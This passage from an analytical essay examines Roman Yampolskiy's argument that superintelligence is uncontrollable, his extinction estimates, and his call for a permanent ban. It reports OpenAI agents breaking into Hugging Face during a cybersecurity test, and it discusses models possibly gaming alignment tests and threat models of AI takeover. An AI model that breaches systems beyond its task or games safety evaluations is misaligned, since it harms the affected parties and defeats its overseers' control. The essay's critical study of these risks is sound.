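Soares limits his claim to present methods, while Yampolskiy's covers AI in general. A new method could therefore prove Yampolskiy wrong even if Soares is right about today's AI. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances if there were 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing. Soares and Yampolskiy agree about that penalty, which probably explains why they sound so alike in interviews.

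Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the more a system acts on its own, the less anybody can direct it. Yampolskiy makes a similar argument, but he holds that autonomy rises with capability, so a smarter machine is automatically less controllable. If a system can be very capable without being very autonomous, people might keep control of it by giving it little freedom to act. Yampolskiy partly accepts this, writing that developers could give up some capability to gain some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial and pose only limited risk.

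Jerry Kaplan thinks the whole debate is "a real clown show". He earned one of the first doctorates in AI, in 1979, and now teaches at Stanford. When Lehmann (2026) asked him how dangerous AI was, in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he called it "complete and absolute nonsense" to fear that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and decide to wipe out humanity. He wants the public to concentrate on near and obvious risks, such as cybersecurity.

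This is a fair answer to much science fiction, but Yampolskiy's argument does not require a machine to come alive or resent anybody. "Superintelligence is not rebelling, it is uncontrollable to begin with," he writes. A system with no feelings could do terrible damage by pursuing a badly chosen goal. Kaplan is more convincing about priorities, since a government can do something about insecure software this year.

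### What today's systems can show

In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings from one of Anthropic's reports on the risks its models pose. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but removed nothing.

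If the models are safe mostly because they are weak, we can learn little from their record about stronger ones. When much stronger models arrive depends partly on how much AI can speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again found that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of research.

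Present systems have also produced evidence on the other side. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's president, Chris Painter, discussed the break-in at a U.S. Senate hearing on "rogue AI" that September (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

The break-in shows that a leading company can lose control of agents far less capable than a superintelligence, which counts against the assumption that developers will manage the easier cases without trouble. It does not show that control is impossible, because better safeguards might have prevented it. People were also able to investigate the incident afterwards and argue about it in the Senate, which they could not do after the failure Yampolskiy fears most.

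Yampolskiy and Soares would both expect today's methods to look unreliable, so neither the reviews nor the break-in can show which of them is right. A safety method that kept working through several large jumps in capability would be more informative, because it would count against Yampolskiy's prediction that every safety mechanism will eventually fail. But he set no deadline, so he could always reply that the failure is still to come.

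Researchers would first need a reliable way to tell whether such a method worked. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether more powerful systems would try to weaken people's control over them or take over completely. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

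## The extinction estimate and the ban he proposes

A person's extinction estimate, often called "p(doom)", is the probability they give that AI will wipe out humanity. Interviewers attribute to Yampolskiy an estimate for the next hundred years, stated to two decimal places. It is probably the most quoted part of his case, but he now says the nines in it do not measure anything.

### Where the figures come from

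Hosts and headline writers supplied nearly all of the figures attributed to Yampolskiy. The 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast transcript has two, "almost 100%" and 99.99% with "many more nines", both from Fridman's introduction. Fridman then asked him how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy all human civilization. Yampolskiy asked for a time frame, without which the probability means little. Fridman chose a hundred years, and Yampolskiy replied with a comparison instead of a number.

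In July 2025 Joe Rogan put Yampolskiy's extinction estimate at about 99.9%. According to Speak AI's machine transcript, Yampolskiy answered that this was "another way of saying we can't control superintelligence indefinitely".

He came closest to adopting a number a month later, in Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy* (2025). The host, Geoff Nielson, asked whether he really put the chance of an AI-caused extinction in the next hundred years at 99.99%, or whether a couple of nines were missing. "Keep adding nines," Yampolskiy said.

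Two later figures are second-hand. *AI Risk Expert* (2026), a blog's summary of his interview with the YouTube host Jack Neel, puts the chance of extinction at 99.99% once somebody has created superintelligence. VladTV's *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity* gives its figure only in the headline.

| Interview | Figure and its source | Event | Time frame | Does it assume superintelligence? |
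|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lex Fridman Podcast, 2024 | "Almost 100%" and 99.99%, from the host | End of human civilization | "Eventually", then 100 years | Unclear |
| Speak AI transcript of Joe Rogan, July 2025 | 99.9%, from the host | Death of humanity | None | Unclear |
| Digital Disruption, August 2025 | 99.99%, from the host; Yampolskiy accepts it | Extinction | 100 years | No |
| *AI Risk Expert*, January 2026 | 99.99%, from a summary | Extinction | None | Yes |
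| VladTV, June 2026 | 99.9%, from the headline | Extinction | None | Unclear |
| The Great Simplification, September 2026 | 99%, from the host | Extinction | None | Yes, as he explains it |

Yampolskiy gave no figure on *Triggernometry* in April 2026, and Konstantin Kisin suggested 99% for the sake of argument, according to The Singju Post's transcript. The 99% in the publicity for The Diary Of CEO's *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025) refers to the share of jobs that AI will take.

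An estimate of extinction risk depends heavily on whether it assumes that superintelligence will be built. Nielson asked Yampolskiy why he said 99.99% and not 100%, or 70%. Yampolskiy gave two reasons: his argument might contain a mistake, and there was a tiny chance that people would be smart enough to build only narrow tools. The second reason makes sense only if the estimate also covers futures in which nobody builds a superintelligence. He was therefore giving these two possibilities, which include the success of his own campaign, a combined chance of less than one in 10,000.

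His reason for adding nines is also faulty. He told Nielson that he keeps meeting people who expect doom for reasons independent of his, and that each one logically adds another nine. But an extra nine cuts the chance of survival to a tenth of its previous value, so each new reason would have to carry a 90% chance of doom by itself. An independent 20% chance of doom would raise an estimate of 99.99% only to 99.992%.

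Later in the same interview he said that a superintelligence, being effectively immortal, might wait decades or centuries before acting, while people grew more dependent on it. "Maybe we have a hundred years of utopia," he said. If that is a serious possibility, he cannot also be 99.99% sure of extinction within a hundred years.

### Death, suffering and loss of purpose

Yampolskiy gives examples of how a superintelligence might kill everyone as a side effect. It might cool the planet because computers run more efficiently in the cold, or turn it into fuel for a journey to another galaxy. He told Kisin that these were hypotheticals "not grounded in anything". He declines to predict the real method because he thinks people could no more foresee it than squirrels planning to kill people could think of guns.

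Yampolskiy considers suffering risk worse than extinction. Torture normally ends when the victim dies, but a malevolent person with an AI that had solved ageing could remove that limit. A superintelligence might also cause pain out of scientific curiosity. These scenarios are hard to rule out, but he gives no probability for them and little reason to expect them. When Hagens asked how to encourage caution without causing fear and paralysis, Yampolskiy said he hoped for fear and paralysis among the developers of superintelligence, and that this was why he mentioned suffering risks.

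If machines did every job, he thinks, governments could solve the money problem by taxing AI companies and robots. But he knows of no "unconditional basic meaning" to go with an unconditional basic income and make up for the loss of purpose, which he calls "I-risk". People who plan to go fishing, he says, will find eight billion others at the lake. He told Hagens that this was still one of the best outcomes, since everyone would be alive, and that he did not expect people to be bored.

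In one paper, Yampolskiy proposes giving each person a private virtual universe. An AI would then have to satisfy only one person in each universe, instead of reconciling the values of eight billion people. The proposal avoids the disagreement about values but does not solve the control problem, because everyone would depend on whatever ran the universes.

Fridman suggested that most bad futures would leave people alive, perhaps in something like a zoo. Yampolskiy accepts that this could happen. He told Kisin that life as a superintelligence's pet would be among the better outcomes, though owners sometimes neuter their pets or have them put down.

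Any probability he gives to outcomes in which people survive, whether in zoos, as pets or in aimless retirement, lowers the probability he can give to extinction. Extinction by this route requires that somebody builds a superintelligence, that people cannot control it, and that it then kills everyone, so its probability is the product of those three probabilities. If they are 95%, 99.9% and 50%, for example, the product is about 47%. The product can reach 99.99% only if each of the three is at least 99.99%. His impossibility results concern only the probability that people cannot control a superintelligence.

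### The "perpetual safety machine"

Instead of giving Fridman a number, Yampolskiy compared controlling superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would run forever without outside energy. Physicists can reject a design for one without inspecting it, because it would break the law of conservation of energy. Yampolskiy argues that lasting control of a superintelligence would require a "perpetual safety machine", which never makes a serious mistake however much the AI improves, whoever tampers with it and whatever it learns. He compares researchers who ask for more money and time to an inventor who wants a billion dollars for a perpetual motion machine, and who might produce better batteries along the way but would never produce the machine.

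When Hagens asked Yampolskiy whether he had changed his 99% figure, he said that it "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". He means it in the same way that anyone would put the odds of building a perpetual motion machine at zero. The Great Simplification's programme notes, *Don’t Build Gods*, call the figure an impossibility claim rather than a calibrated forecast.

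But no law of safety is as well established as conservation of energy, and his own technical results fall well short of such a law. The comparison with perpetual motion also leaves out maintenance. A clock is not a perpetual motion machine, but it can run for centuries if somebody winds it every week. People could likewise keep repairing and improving their safeguards. Yampolskiy answers that they would have to keep up with an adversary that was smarter than them and still improving, so the argument again depends on how the risk changes over time.

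Yampolskiy told Rogan that if a system makes a billion decisions a minute and one in a billion is a mistake, "in ten minutes, you are screwed". The system would make about ten mistakes, but this is fatal only if almost any mistake can kill everyone. If only one mistake in a billion were fatal, the system would have about a 5% chance of making a fatal mistake in a century.

The same kind of arithmetic works for yearly risks. If the chance of disaster is *r* every year, the chance of at least one disaster in a hundred years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^100.

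| Yearly risk | Chance of disaster within 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% |
| 4.5% every year | 99% |
| 6.7% every year | 99.9% |
| 8.8% every year | 99.99% |
| 10% at first, halving every ten years | 78% |
| 1% at first, halving every year | Just under 2% |

Even if a technology had a one-in-ten chance of ending the world in its first year, humanity would have a better than one-in-five chance of surviving if that annual risk halved every decade. For the probability of extinction to reach 99.9%, the annual risk has to stay high for decades or keep rising again after it falls.

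Yampolskiy offers several reasons to expect that. He told Fridman that more computing power reliably makes AI more capable, but ten times the money does not buy ten times the safety. He describes safety research as a fractal, in which each problem, examined closely, contains ten more. A superintelligence would also build a more capable successor and face the same problem of controlling it, so the work would never be finished.

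These are reasons to worry, but they are mostly impressions of how research has gone. He supports his point about funding by saying he could easily name ten breakthrough papers in machine learning but would struggle to name equally important ones in safety. AI has since made some safety work much easier, such as proving properties of software, but only when engineers can state exactly what they want.

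He also argues that people won't learn from accidents. He says small failures act like vaccines, making the public more tolerant of larger ones, much as people came to accept road deaths because cars spread gradually. Some of what he told Hagens in September 2026 suggests otherwise. He listed as positive signs that the federal government had banned a few models, that leaders of top laboratories had said they might be open to pausing, and that perhaps 1,200 employees had asked the government for a way to slow down. These signs don't prove that the risk will fall quickly, but people were evidently not just getting used to the danger.

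### How other estimates compare

Yampolskiy told Rogan that surveys of machine-learning experts were giving a 30% chance of doom. In the best-known survey, which AI Impacts published in January 2024, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Those figures covered permanent and severe loss of human power as well as extinction.

Recent estimates from prominent people are higher than that median but far below his. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) collected several in September, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has said 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk as much as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance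 that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

These are the views of a few famous people, so they do not show what the whole field thinks. They also can't be compared directly, because Hubinger's estimate covers ten years and Amodei's covers a broader range of disasters. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that month, sounds closer to Yampolskiy. He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and says that most people "could die" if that happens. Unlike Yampolskiy, he leaves open the possibility that better alignment would change the outcome.

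A further objection is that no argument of this kind could justify an estimate of 99.99%. Suppose Yampolskiy's argument, if sound, made extinction certain, but had a 5% chance of containing a serious error. If the risk given such an error were 20%, his estimate should be 96%. To say 99.99%, he must be almost sure that a long argument about an unprecedented technology has no important flaw. His own work on verification is a reason to avoid such confidence, and he and Brcic write in their survey that nobody has rigorously proved the central result.

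His reply to Hagens largely concedes this. If the nines do not measure anything, the figure expresses his conviction that control is impossible, and it is misleading to compare it with Hubinger's 10% as if both were forecasts.

He could argue for a ban even with a much lower estimate of the risk. As Axios points out, almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Yampolskiy similarly told Fridman in 2024 that it seemed irrational to bet all of humanity even if the chance of being wrong was only 10%.

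### Narrow AI and a permanent ban

Yampolskiy wants developers to stop training systems on all the data they can find and instead build a separate tool for each problem. His favourite example is protein folding, where a narrow system solved an important problem in biology and its makers won a Nobel Prize. Such a tool doesn't drive cars or play chess, and a person decides how to use it. He thinks similar tools could detect breast cancer early, cure diseases one at a time and perhaps slow ageing.

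His position on general superintelligence has hardened. In 2024 he told Fridman that he wanted developers to pause until they could explain, predict, control and verify their systems. If he was right that they never could, the pause would become a permanent ban; otherwise, they could go ahead. According to VladTV's description of his June 2026 interview, he still wanted a moratorium until adequate safety measures existed, but in September he told Hagens that "A pause is not enough" and that the ban had to be permanent.

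The conditional version of the ban is easier to defend because less would be lost if his impossibility argument turned out to be wrong. That advantage depends on setting a condition developers could meet, since a demand for perfect safety would amount to a permanent ban.

The nearest legislative proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026.

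#### Could anybody enforce it?

Yampolskiy gave Fridman some of the best reasons to doubt that a ban would work. He said that if one country banned development, developers could move to another. Training a leading model in 2024 took a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but he said "any kid in the garage" could do it if the necessary computing power ever fit on a desktop. He also said governments could not properly monitor training runs in progress. He called much of the regulation "security theater" but supported it because it would slow companies down and move money from computing to lawyers.

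He now hopes self-interest will stop leaders from building superintelligence. He argues that a president or a Communist Party leader who creates something more capable than all of humanity is no longer in charge, so neither should want to. Kisin objected that countries might promise not to build it and then do so in secret, as some have done with nuclear weapons. Yampolskiy replied that cheating would bring no advantage, because a nuclear weapon is a tool that somebody must decide to use, whereas creating an uncontrolled superintelligence is enough to destroy its creator.

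This works only on leaders who believe him. A government that thought the risk was 10%, or trusted its own engineers to keep control, might still cheat. Yampolskiy also accepts that better AI brings military advantages until it reaches superintelligence. Rivals would have good reason to get as close to that threshold as they could, but he says developers learn what a model can do only after training it.

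A permanent ban also has to meet the standard he sets for AI safety, because one successful violation could cause human extinction. If there were a 1% chance each year that somebody broke the ban, the chance of it failing within a century would be 63%. Enforcing it should at least be easier than controlling a superintelligence, because inspectors would only have to restrain other people before one existed. He told Hagens that people can usually restrain one another because they have roughly equal power and intelligence.

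#### Would narrow systems stay narrow?

Yampolskiy admits that the boundary between narrow and general systems is fuzzy. He told Nielson that a sufficiently advanced narrow system tends to drift towards general abilities, or somebody could quickly repurpose it. He still thinks narrow training is much safer, because a system trained only on chess is very unlikely to learn synthetic biology.

The history of language models supports his emphasis on data. Predicting the next word looks narrow as a task, but the models learned far more than grammar from it because the text covered almost everything people write about. He told Digital Disruption that he had not expected "glorified" autocomplete to become so capable. A rule that restricted only a system's stated task would not have covered these models, though one about training data might have. Regulators would still have to decide how much biology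 or engineering a "narrow" tool could learn.

#### What would people give up?

Francis Foster, Kisin's co-host, raised the possibility of a cure for cancer. Yampolskiy answered that narrow tools could provide nearly all such benefits, and he had told Nielson that there was no reason to gamble everything for "another 1% of wealth". But he also told Foster that companies were pursuing general AI because free labour, mental and physical, might be worth $10 trillion a year. Narrow tools that leave people in charge would not deliver most of that value.

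He can reply that the money is worthless to the dead, and that replacing all human labour is part of what he wants to prevent. That is a strong reply if extinction is nearly certain. If the risk is much lower, or falls with further work, a permanent ban could mean giving up much wealth and medical discoveries that depend on combining knowledge from many fields. Protein folding shows that a narrow system can be very useful, but it was an unusually well-defined problem, and he has not shown that most of medicine can be divided into problems like it.
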